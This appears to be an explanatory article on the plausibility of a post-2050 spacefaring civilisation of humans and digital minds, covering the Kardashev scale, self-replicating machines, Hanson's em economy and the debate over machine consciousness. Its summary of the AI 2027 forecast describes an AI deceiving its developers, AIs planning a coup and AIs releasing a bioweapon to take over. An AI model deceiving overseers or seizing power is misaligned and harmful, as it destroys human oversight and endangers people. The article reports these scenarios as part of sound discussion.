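# A spacefaring civilisation of humans and digital minds after 2050: how plausible it is and how its long-term futures are judged

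## What future is being imagined, and where did the idea come from?

A spacefaring civilisation of humans and digital minds is a hypothetical future in which people and thinking machines live across the solar system, and eventually around other stars, with most of the minds running on computers. Engineers, astronomers, philosophers and novelists have described versions of it for about a century. In the simplest version, computers come to do the work of human minds, and some of them have experiences of their own. Robots and factories build more robots and factories, and this industry moves into space, where there is far more sunlight and raw material. Some of its products then leave for other stars. In *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), an essay on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, the first travellers are autonomous ships carrying machine intellects, and humans perhaps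 follow one day.

That is at least six claims rolled into one:

1. Minds can run on computers.
2. Machines can build machines without human labour.
3. Industry can move off Earth.
4. Craft can reach other stars.
5. Someone wants to do all this, and goes on wanting it.
6. Civilisation survives long enough.

The full scenario needs all six claims to be true, so it can be improbable even if each claim is plausible. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the claims are not really independent, since an AI that could run a factory unaided could probably help to design a starship.

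Some version of this future could still happen if one of the claims behind it is false. If computers cannot host minds, robots could still spread from world to world, though nobody aboard would experience the trip. If travel to other stars is infeasible, the civilisation could still use the solar system, including nearly all of the Sun's light. If machines always need human labour, expansion can go only as fast as human settlement. If industry has to stay on Earth, digital minds could still fill buildings here. If nobody wants to leave, the civilisation stays small by choice. Early human extinction, however, would end every version unless the machines survived.

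Four questions about such a future are easy to confuse: whether physics allows it, how likely it is, when it might happen, and whether it would be good. Showing that the Sun gives off enough energy answers only the first.

### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Digital mind | A computer system capable of subjective experience, whether a copy of a brain or an AI | A phone assistant, if it could really feel bored |
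| Brain emulation | A computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would | A laptop program that plays an old console's games without the console |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do | A new employee who can learn any desk job in the building, where a chess program can only play chess |
| Industrial explosion | Very fast growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves without human labour | Yeast multiplying in dough |
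| Doubling time | The time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large | About ten years for savings at 7 per cent interest |
| Dyson swarm | A large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much of its output | A solar farm whose panels surround the lamp |
| Self-replicating probe | A spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on | A dandelion seed, which grows from local soil and releases more seeds |
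| Exploratory engineering | Working out from known physics what future technology could do, without claiming when it will exist | Calculating how much weight a bridge of a given design could bear, with no plans to build it |
| Reachable universe | The part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever arrive at, given cosmic expansion | The buses you can still catch when all of them are pulling away |
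| Lock-in | A state that fixes some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, for a very long time | The QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted the typewriter |
| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential | For one person, death or an irreversible coma, as against a broken leg |
| Expected value | The sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability | A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of £50, worth 50p on average |

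Terminology varies between writers. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) introduces AGI as an artificial life form more intelligent than today's humans, which is a stricter definition than most people use. Many authors also call making a brain emulation "uploading".

### The Kardashev scale

Writers on this subject often rank civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed this ranking in 1964 to help the search for extraterrestrial signals. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later added decimal values to the scale and made each whole step a ten-billion-fold increase in power.

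| Type | Kardashev's description | Kardashev's figure | On Sagan's decimal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to Earth's in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² watts | 10¹⁶ watts |
| II | Able to harness the energy of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10²⁶ watts |
| III | Energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 10³⁶ watts |

The decimal version uses the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Ćirković (2016) applied such a formula to human power use in 2012, about 1.77 × 10¹³ watts, and put humanity at Type 0.72. Because the scale is logarithmic, Type 1.0 would take more than 500 times as much power. The sunlight arriving at Earth would be enough, at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or some ten thousand times what people used in 2012.

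Textbooks usually describe Type I on the Kardashev scale as command of a whole planet's energy, but Kardashev meant the level Earth had already reached when he wrote, so humanity is Type I by his figure and falls short by Sagan's. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) points to another ambiguity, between using a star's energy and using a comparable amount from somewhere else. It is unclear whether a civilisation that matched the Sun's output with fusion reactors would be Type II.

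Ćirković stresses that Kardashev offered the scale as a practical guide to what searches might find. It does not predict how any civilisation, including ours, will develop. Kardashev did calculate that power use growing at 1 per cent a year would reach the stellar level in 3,200 years and the galactic level in 5,800, but this only extrapolates a constant growth rate. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation starting from one star could take over all of it in 5,800.

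### How the idea grew

Nikolai Fyodorov, who founded the philosophical movement Cosmism in nineteenth-century Russia, thought humans would have to travel to the stars to become immortal. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky took up his ideas. But J. D. Bernal, a physicist working in Britain, was the first to describe the scenario in something like its modern engineering form, in 1929.

In Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, people leave planets to live in hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids and powered by sunlight. Bernal argued for leaving because even if humanity used all the sunlight reaching Earth, it would waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Each globe would house perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people, and its main activity would be building another globe against its outer wall until the new one could support itself. As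 the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and raw material, and sooner or later this competition would drive a colony to set out for another star, on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years.

Bernal also imagined changing the travellers themselves, by keeping a brain alive in a cylinder and wiring it to artificial senses and limbs, and eventually to other brains. He thought synthetic parts could replace the brain's cells one at a time without any break in consciousness. He called colonising space and mechanising the body "obviously complementary", since a mind without most of its body needs far less air and water. He was writing before electronic computers, so the minds he imagined live inside machinery but are not programs that could be copied or transmitted.

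He gave the whole scheme "about an even chance" of coming true. He based this on an analysis of where science and society were heading rather than on a calculation, so the number is best read as a measure of his confidence. He also doubted that everyone would take part. A minority of scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the population, might change themselves and leave. Unaltered humanity might then keep the Earth as a kind of zoo, so well run that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one.

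The English novelist Olaf Stapledon extended this idea to the whole galaxy in *Star Maker* (1937). The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace* quotes the passage that later readers seized on, in which every solar system is surrounded by "a gauze of light traps" and the whole galaxy grows dim. A civilisation could therefore become large enough to change what a distant astronomer sees. Stapledon did not treat growth as automatic. At one point his most advanced worlds stop founding new ones and turn to contemplation, and they resume expanding only when they decide that a richer mental life requires more worlds. As fiction, the novel proves nothing about real motives, but it is an early work that distinguishes the ability to expand from the wish to do so.

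Neither man had explained how a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. The mathematician John von Neumann did so in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He left most of the work unpublished when he died in 1957, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). The design has four parts: a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller that runs the other two, and a blueprint of all three devices. The controller first has the constructor read the blueprint and build a new constructor, copier and controller. Then it has the copier duplicate the blueprint, and it places the duplicate in the new machine.

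Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same with DNA. If the machine didn't copy the blueprint this way, the blueprint would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on for ever. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines that could do any kind of useful work as well as reproduce, which an expanding industry would need.

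This proof dealt only with logic, though, and was far from a design for a factory. In von Neumann's first model, the machine picks finished parts from a "sea" around it, and Freitas and Merkle note that the model ignores force, energy and fuel. A real system would first have to mine and refine its materials.

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, put numbers on the energy side in 1960. In Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the argument runs through four quantities:

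- Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies population and industry by a million million in about 3,000 years.
- Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick.
- A layer that thick could be habitable and could hold the machinery for using the sunlight that falls on it.

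He was struck that these fit together, and concluded that, barring accidents, "Malthusian pressures" (population growing until it meets the limit of its resources) would drive an intelligent species to enclose its star. The star would no longer be visible, but its energy would escape as infrared radiation at a wavelength of around ten microns, which astronomers could look for with telescopes on Earth.

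The mass and energy figures are physics, but the argument depends mostly on an assumption about behaviour, that population keeps growing for thousands of years. The 800-year figure also presupposes that all of the Sun's light is already being captured, which is what the structure is being built to do. Dyson wrote that he was describing what may have happened in other systems, not what would happen in ours, and in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) he called the sphere "a little joke". He had in mind what slides from the SETI Institute (2018) describe as a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits, not a rigid ball, hence the term Dyson swarm.

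Four years later, Kardashev added the scale already described. By the mid-1960s, writers had proposed habitats, self-copying machines and an energy budget, but the inhabitants they imagined were still more or less biological.

Computers changed that slowly. In the lectures printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann compared the roughly 20,000 vacuum tubes of ENIAC, the largest computer of the day, with the some ten billion neurons in a brain. According to Hein, by 1986 the physicist Frank Tipler, writing with John Barrow, had proposed putting minds on computers aboard interstellar probes. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a vivid account of the transfer in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and program, and when the two feel the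 same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, but in Moravec's account the patient has survived. Unlike Bernal, who had imagined replacing the brain's parts, Moravec imagined replacing the whole brain with software, which can be copied and sent by radio. The "mind children" of his title are intelligent machines, which he regarded as humanity's offspring whether or not any human mind is ever transferred to a computer.

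In 2001, Robert Bradbury combined this with Dyson's swarm in the "matrioshka brain", layers of orbiting computers that use a star's entire energy output for computation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added an ethical argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that if space could support so many worthwhile lives, delaying settlement would lose an enormous number of them, and never settling would lose far more. This shifted the subject, which had mostly been about what could happen, to what people ought to do now.

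### Why 2050?

None of these works singles out the year 2050. Bernal put no date on his globes, and Dyson and Kardashev used timescales of thousands of years because they assumed 1 per cent annual growth, which doubles power use about every 70 years. Getting from Kardashev's Type I to his Type II takes about 47 doublings. If self-expanding factories could double their output every year, that would take 47 years instead of 3,200. Factories may not be able to sustain that pace, but the possibility is why people now discuss reaching Type II this century, when Kardashev's calculation put it after the year 5000.

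The year 2050 is a convenient marker, and no theory makes it a threshold. It lies beyond most ordinary planning by firms and governments, and near the middle of many forecasts of AGI, though some forecasters now name much earlier dates. Hein also arrived at this period in 2016 by extrapolating computing trends from the hardware of the time. He estimated that a probe with the processing power of a human brain might weigh between dozens and hundreds of tons by 2050 to 2060, but this gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one. If AGI arrived in 2035 or 2090, the claims about factories, starships and motives would need the same arguments.

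## What do the main scenarios look like?

The best-known scenarios differ on who would expand into space, and the most detailed one is set almost entirely on Earth. Some are forecasts, some work out the consequences of a single invention, and one mostly describes the future its author would like to see.

### Copied brains competing for work

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, supposes that brain emulations ("ems") will be the first machines able to do most human jobs. Someone scans a human brain, trains the resulting em for a job and copies it a million times. Hanson expects this in the next century or so. He takes cheap ems as given and uses standard physics, economics and social science to work out what would follow, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation.

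Most of his scenario follows from how copying ems affects wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job pays $40 an hour and the computer needed to run one em costs $2 an hour.

1. Whoever runs one more copy gains $38 an hour, so more copies appear.
2. Each extra worker adds a little less than the last, because more workers now share the same machines and buildings. The wage drops, say to $20.
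3. A copy still earns far more than it costs, so copying continues. Human workers take some twenty years to raise, but a new em needs only a blank computer.
4. If every em came from the same person, the copies might agree to hold out for more. Hanson thinks that about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, plus about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, would bring nearly all wages down.
5. Copying stops paying once the wage is close to $2. Hanson expects wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which here means $8 or less.

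In a Malthusian economy, population growth keeps wages near subsistence. Bryan Caplan, a colleague and harsh critic of Hanson, writes on Econlib that this model has failed for biological humans for centuries, but he agrees that it would work for minds that anyone can copy like software. The reasoning doesn't depend on brain emulations, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to AGI. Artificial workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they work with, because the world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network, for example, would be a huge project. A wage that pays for a computer may not pay for food, so biological people would need some other income. In Hanson's scenario, they live comfortably on the margins.

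Ems are poor in that they earn little more than their upkeep, but they need not feel hunger or pain, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. They may work 12 hours of each day they experience. Most are short-lived copies that do one task, often for about a subjective hour, and then end or retire. Hanson says ems would regard ending as forgetting an afternoon's work, not as dying. All the copies of one person form a "clan", and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Clans and a few crowded city-states hold political power. Strong rulers can stay in power more easily because they can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of themselves. One vote per em works badly, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed.

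The em economy grows quickly because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, and Hanson estimates that it would double every few weeks. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly 600 years. The em could pause itself for the trip, but by the time it arrived, an economy that doubled every three weeks would be about a thousand times larger. Hanson therefore thinks that fast ems would have little interest in leaving. He also expects the whole era to last only a year or two by the calendar, but he extrapolates this from the foraging, farming and industrial eras, which are a small sample. If he is right, the em economy would precede a spacefaring civilisation, and he says little about what comes after.

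Caplan thinks the ems would be slaves. In a post on Econlib (2016), he argues that humans have the power at the beginning because they choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and that they feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human. Law and morality aside, he thinks an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is uncertainty about what they are capable of. Cheap copies of a known brain remove that uncertainty, so employers would pick docile people and copy them. In an exchange Hanson posted on Overcoming Bias as *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan says that if this is right, at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong.

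Hanson answers in the book that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em, since a free one already works for little more than the cost of running it. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from people who either expected decent treatment or were killed against their will. He also doubts that most of the book depends much on whether ems are docile.

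The point about wages is only partly convincing. If wages settled at four times the hardware cost, an owner who paid only for the hardware could keep three quarters of them. And the volunteers' expectations would protect them only if someone enforced those expectations after the scan.

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted nearly all of Hanson's analysis of a world with cheap ems but disputed how likely such a world is, according to Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson claims less expertise on that question. His scenario requires other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and this now looks like its weakest assumption. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best AI models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on a test of hard science questions, and that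 two years later the best models outscored experts with PhDs. Doing well on a test doesn't show that AI can do a job, but if AI takes over jobs before ems arrive, copied AIs will push wages down, as Epoch AI describes, and Hanson's clans may never exist.

### Settlement soon after AGI

*AI 2027* describes the fastest route into space. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project published this forecast, written as a story, in 2025. The story splits into different endings after an invented company, OpenBrain, suspects that its best AI is deceiving it. In the slowdown ending, the company's Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and its researchers rebuild the AI so that they can read its reasoning. A superintelligent successor exists by April 2028. Converted car factories start making robots and are on course to produce a million a month. The United States and China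 sign a treaty in July 2028, and an AI they designed together enforces it. Around 2030, a bloodless coup planned by the AIs brings elections to China, and countries join a world government that is branded as the United Nations but controlled by the United States. Rockets then begin to launch, and people terraform and settle the solar system.

In this ending, power belongs to the committee whose orders the AIs obey, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The story leaves open what rights digital minds should have, and whether people may upload their brains and make as many copies as they like. It also doesn't make clear whether most of the new settlers would be biological.

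In the other ending, the race continues, and the AIs release a biological weapon in 2030 that kills almost everyone. By 2035 the AIs have put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, they also send out self-replicating probes. The industry is much the same as in the slowdown ending.

Until the attack, the public sees nearly the same things in both endings of AI 2027: a treaty, an economic boom, a run of medical cures and growing trust in the AIs. This makes it hard to believe that anyone in the slowdown ending could be sure which ending they were in, especially as AIs wrote most of the safety case for the superintelligent model. AI 2027 answers that the researchers could read the earlier models' thoughts, notice bad goals and try again until the training worked. This requires the readable models to be trustworthy enough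 to help build one that humans can't read, and all of this takes about six months in the story. AI 2027 says that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026. It estimates that the step from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats humans at everything, which takes about a year in the story, could go up to five times slower or faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the total research effort of humans within two decades, and that its effort would then grow so quickly that the world would make a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Robots would replace human workers in factories, and an industrial explosion would follow. The first missions to other stars could carry a "seed" instead of living people, with enough information and machinery to start a civilisation on arrival. Whichever country or company reached other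 stars first could gain a lasting advantage unless states had already agreed on rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't present this scenario as a story or give a date for settlement.

Many of the minds in this future would be AIs, and possibly nobody would know whether they could feel anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want companions that seem to have feelings, but they also expect developers to have commercial reasons to train AIs to deny having feelings or to prefer servitude. Caplan's worry about docile ems therefore also arises for minds that were never human.

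The physical side of research could slow this progress, because experiments take time, drug trials can't be rushed, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a huge supply of AI labour would design much better experiments and get more out of existing data, and that simulation could replace some physical work. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the growth in research effort needed for a century of progress from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with humans.

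They also argue that the slowest fields don't limit average progress, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. This supports their general claim more than it supports the plausibility of space settlement, because settlement needs progress in particular fields such as mining, launch and manufacturing.

### Digital people with control over their surroundings

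*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, concentrates on what would change if people were software. Karnofsky took much of his inspiration from Hanson, but he finds Hanson's book too specific and doesn't expect a real world of digital minds to look much like it. His central case is a simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment, though he also counts stranger minds as digital people if they are in some sense humanity's descendants. He assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights. He gives no date for their arrival, but he argues that advances in AI this century could lead to digital people quickly.

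Digital people would drive economic growth because they could be copied and run at high speed. A digital person could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a biological one, or make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill and then copy only the most successful. Karnofsky thinks the economy might double every year or even every month.

Copying would also let people experiment with their own lives. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years at high speed and then compare the copy with the original. Karnofsky suggests that the copy might cooperate because it shared the original's goals, in return for a pleasant retirement, or because it cared about the original as much as about itself. The original could also estimate the odds of cooperation by introspection, since the copy would start with the same mind.

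Whoever controls a virtual environment controls nearly everything about life inside it. That person could abolish hunger, disease and violence, or could hold the inhabitants under a tyranny more complete than any on Earth. They could also program the environment to undo political change, which might preserve a dictatorship or a bill of rights. Karnofsky's example of a bad rule is letting anyone who owns a server run whatever they like on it, including copies of other people. He thinks digital people would go into space when they ran short of energy and metal for more computers. This would be much easier for them than for biological humans, because they could live anywhere a computer could run.

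Karnofsky's premises include rights for digital people that Caplan expects nobody to grant. Karnofsky also says that digital people could be free of material need apart from computing resources, but in Hanson's world those resources take up nearly all of an em's pay. If copying were unrestricted, digital people might have to spend most of their time working to pay for their own electricity. Hanson thinks limiting copying would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Karnofsky says a future with digital people could be very good or very bad, and that a good one would at least require protecting basic rights from the start.

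### Taking the biosphere along

In *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human*, Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth writes that he would like the whole biosphere to spread beyond Earth, with people and machines as parts of it. He thinks the choice between sending robots and sending people is too narrow. The expansion would start with sealed habitats on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids, where plants, animals and microbes would recycle air, water and food. Builders would make the habitats from local material, or grow them. Life would then spread further as technology improved and organisms adapted, either naturally or with help.

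He would bring so much life because people depend on it. Supporting one person in an industrialised country takes roughly 3 to 10 hectares of land. The International Space Station, which has about the volume of a Boeing 747, relies on Earth for more than a tonne of supplies per astronaut each year. The most ambitious attempt at a sealed ecosystem so far was Biosphere 2, in Arizona in the early 1990s. It enclosed eight people with a rainforest, wetlands and a coral reef on a little over three acres, but carbon dioxide levels were unstable and the crew quarrelled.

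Wordsworth also expects conscious machines sooner or later, so his future includes digital minds. But he points out that no machine in space has yet taken in raw material and used it to repair itself and grow, as bacteria do. Electronics depend on long supply chains on Earth. Even the quartz sand for silicon chips is very rare elsewhere in the solar system, and it is common here because of billions of years of plate tectonics and water. He offers no timetable, and on government he says mainly that the ultra-wealthy shouldn't settle these matters by themselves.

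Centauri Dreams published a sympathetic commentary, which notes that Wordsworth doesn't discuss travel between stars. A reader's comment on it disagrees with him, arguing that machines wouldn't have to copy themselves the way a cell does. They could make most of their own parts, import the difficult components and carry a library of blueprints for other machines, including new designs for new places. The reader says evolution can't keep up with that. Wordsworth's remarks about supply chains partly answer this, because the difficult components are the ones that are hard to make off Earth. That may not always be true, and he himself calls a machine-only future "certainly plausible". He says the spread of the biosphere seems to him the most interesting and inspiring possibility. That is a judgement about what would be good, and someone could share it and still think a machine-only future more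 likely.

### Staying on Earth

The astrophysicist Tom Murphy strongly suspects that humans will never live in space. On his blog Do the Math, he argues that enthusiasts extrapolate from an abnormal period of history, ignore ecology and politics, and have demonstrated, by his guess, a thousandth of the technology they would need. He expects limits to keep people on Earth, though others might stay by choice, as Hanson's fast ems mostly would. Murphy describes no government and sets no date because he doesn't expect humans to settle space.

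In 2025 Murphy published an exchange with another astrophysicist, whom he doesn't name, who argued that anything the laws of nature permit will eventually happen, so it is arrogant to say that settlement never will. Murphy replied that something can be physically possible and still never happen, and used digital photographs as an example. A colour image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 21.7 million different forms. All of them are physically possible, but even if a new one appeared every nanosecond for as long as stars shine, almost none of them would ever exist.

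The opponent then appealed to an infinite multiverse, in which everything possible happens somewhere. In doing so, the opponent conceded the original dispute, which was about what humans from this planet will do.

Murphy's argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't prove as much as he needs it to. Nobody is trying to produce those photographs, whereas some people are trying hard to settle space, and deliberate effort makes some unlikely things happen. His example of a castle held up in the sky by rockets and propellers fits better, because people could build one if they wanted it badly enough, but they won't. Whether a Mars colony is like that castle depends on how much it would cost and how much people want it, and we can't learn either of those by counting possibilities.

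### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Who expands | What minds exist | What drives growth | Who governs | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em economy (Hanson) | Ems, mostly in a few cities on Earth | Brain emulations, with humans on the margins | Factories that make workers as fast as machines | Clans and city-states, some with strong rulers | In the next century or so, for a year or two |
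| Slowdown ending (*AI 2027*) | People, with superintelligent AIs | Humans and AIs; rules on uploading undecided | Robot factories | A small committee, then a US-led world government | Around 2030 |
| Intelligence explosion (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | States or companies, later "seed" missions | Humans, and AIs that may or may not be conscious | Automated research, then automated industry | First movers, unless states agree on rules | AI matches human research within two decades; settlement undated |
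| Digital people (*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*) | Digital people | Simulated humans and stranger descendants | Copying and speed-up | Whoever controls the servers, within whatever rights exist | Possibly this century |
| Spreading biosphere (Wordsworth) | Ecosystems, including people and machines | Humans, other animals, probably conscious machines | Habitats from local material, and adaptation | A wide public, he hopes | Gradual, no date |
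| Earthbound future (Do the Math) | No humans | Humans and other animals; digital minds not discussed | No expansion to drive | Not specified | Indefinitely |

The first four scenarios in the table all assume that factories will be able to make workers. Without that assumption, they would not have doubling times of weeks, months or a year. The growth does not depend on the workers being conscious in any of the four.

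The four scenarios differ most in who controls the copying of digital minds. Hanson's low wages arise when nobody restricts copying, and Karnofsky's better future requires somebody to protect the copies. The world government in *AI 2027* could probably do that, but only because a few people hold an alarming amount of power. A government strong enough to police every server might be a bigger danger than low wages.

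Wordsworth and Murphy agree that technological society still depends on Earth's living systems, but Wordsworth treats this as a problem that people can solve over time, while Murphy doubts they ever will. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to make industry self-sustaining, which experience could test. A factory on the Moon that mined and refined its own materials and rebuilt all its own parts would remove Wordsworth's main doubt about machines, but it would not refute Murphy, because his prediction is about people.

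Several of these futures could happen one after another, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100 per cent. An em economy could last two years and then give way to something like Karnofsky's world, and robots could fill the solar system long before the first sealed forest grew on Mars.

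## Could a computer host a mind?

Whether a computer can do what a mind does is a separate question from whether it would feel anything while doing it. Performance tests can settle the first question, and AI systems already do a good deal of work that used to need a person. There is no agreed test for feeling, so even a very capable chatbot may not be a digital mind.

### Is the right organisation enough?

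Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, a larger share than any rival view received.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for it. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the parts and the outside world change one another's states. He claims that anything organised like a conscious brain, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences as that brain. "Fine enough" means detailed enough to fix everything the brain is disposed to do, and he thinks that the level of single neurons probably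 suffices. The argument starts by supposing that he is wrong:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of your brain, organised exactly as yours is, feels nothing.
2. Replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. Replace another, and carry on until only chips are left. Your organisation never changes, so neither does your behaviour.
3. You had experiences at the start and have none at the end, so they either vanished at some point or faded.
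4. If they vanished, swapping a single neuron switched off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If they faded, someone halfway through (Chalmers calls him Joe) sees a tepid pink while insisting that the basketball players' shirts are bright red. Joe reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the copy probably does have experiences.

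The copy might still have different experiences, such as seeing blue where you see red. Chalmers replies that if full replacement turned red into blue, then replacing some tenth of the brain would change the colour enough that you would expect to notice. He imagines a chip version of that tenth installed next to the original tissue, with a switch between them, like the button in Moravec's story. Each flip would change the colour you saw, but you would never notice, because your thinking would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even less believable than Joe's case.

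He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It also assumes that a chip can affect neighbouring neurons in every way a neuron does. If no chip can, he says, then silicon copies of brains are impossible, but his principle still stands. That is a fair defence of the principle, though uploading a person to silicon would then be impossible.

An ordinary computer raises a further difficulty because, instead of billions of chips wired together like neurons, it has far fewer processors, which update the simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers covers this case by replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then letting these people take over one another's jobs until one person runs the whole brain from written records. He thinks the experience survives if the pattern of causes does. Many people who accept the silicon neurons will reject this step. One respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey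 preferred neuromorphic hardware, which is modelled on the brain, because it would more clearly reproduce the brain's functions, while a program arguably only simulates them.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

The philosopher John Searle thought that the right organisation was not enough for consciousness, because you could build it from water pipes and the pipes would not be conscious. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons are conscious, even though that seems just as strange.

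Searle also had a reply to gradual replacement. He imagined that as chips replace your neurons, your vision shrinks and you want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear yourself calmly report a red object. On this account, you still know what you are experiencing but have lost control of what you say. Chalmers objects that the panic would have to happen somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons behave as they would have without the chips, and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done, so nothing is left to carry the thought "I can't see".

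The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Besides passing on signals, a neuron burns fuel and repairs itself to stay alive, and experience may have more to do with staying alive than with signalling. If so, a chip that copies only the signals would leave out the processes that experience most depends on.

Chalmers objects to these views by pointing out that the molecules in a healthy brain change all the time while its functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be shifting constantly without our noticing. Someone who thinks experience depends on life can answer that metabolism continues while the molecules are replaced. That answer works for healthy brains, but Joe is still a problem, since half of his brain has no metabolism and he notices nothing wrong.

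In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Andreas Mogensen avoids the choice between vanishing and fading by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does, and that conscious brain activity is holistic, so it can't simply be divided into bits of experience. If both assumptions are right, experience might pass through a stage where there is no fact about whether it is present, and nobody would ever be in Joe's position.

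We think rational people generally know what they are experiencing, but all our evidence for this comes from people with biological brains. Chalmers discusses patients who are blind and deny it, but sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and that of Joe, the half-silicon person in his thought experiment, is not. He is right about the difference, but nobody has ever met a half-silicon person, and such a person's reports would be the same whether or not silicon could support experience.

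The gradual replacement argument gives a decent reason to expect that a faithful copy of a brain would feel something, but much less reason to expect this of an AI that isn't copied from a brain.

### Copying a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. An emulation produces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the behaviour. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up.

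To emulate a brain, researchers would first scan it, which destroys it. They preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers would next have to work out how the neurons behave, because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how easily each neuron fires. Finally, a computer would run the network, connected to a real or virtual body.

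The neuron counts below are from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with tracing and checking still under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | A complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord |
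| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain |

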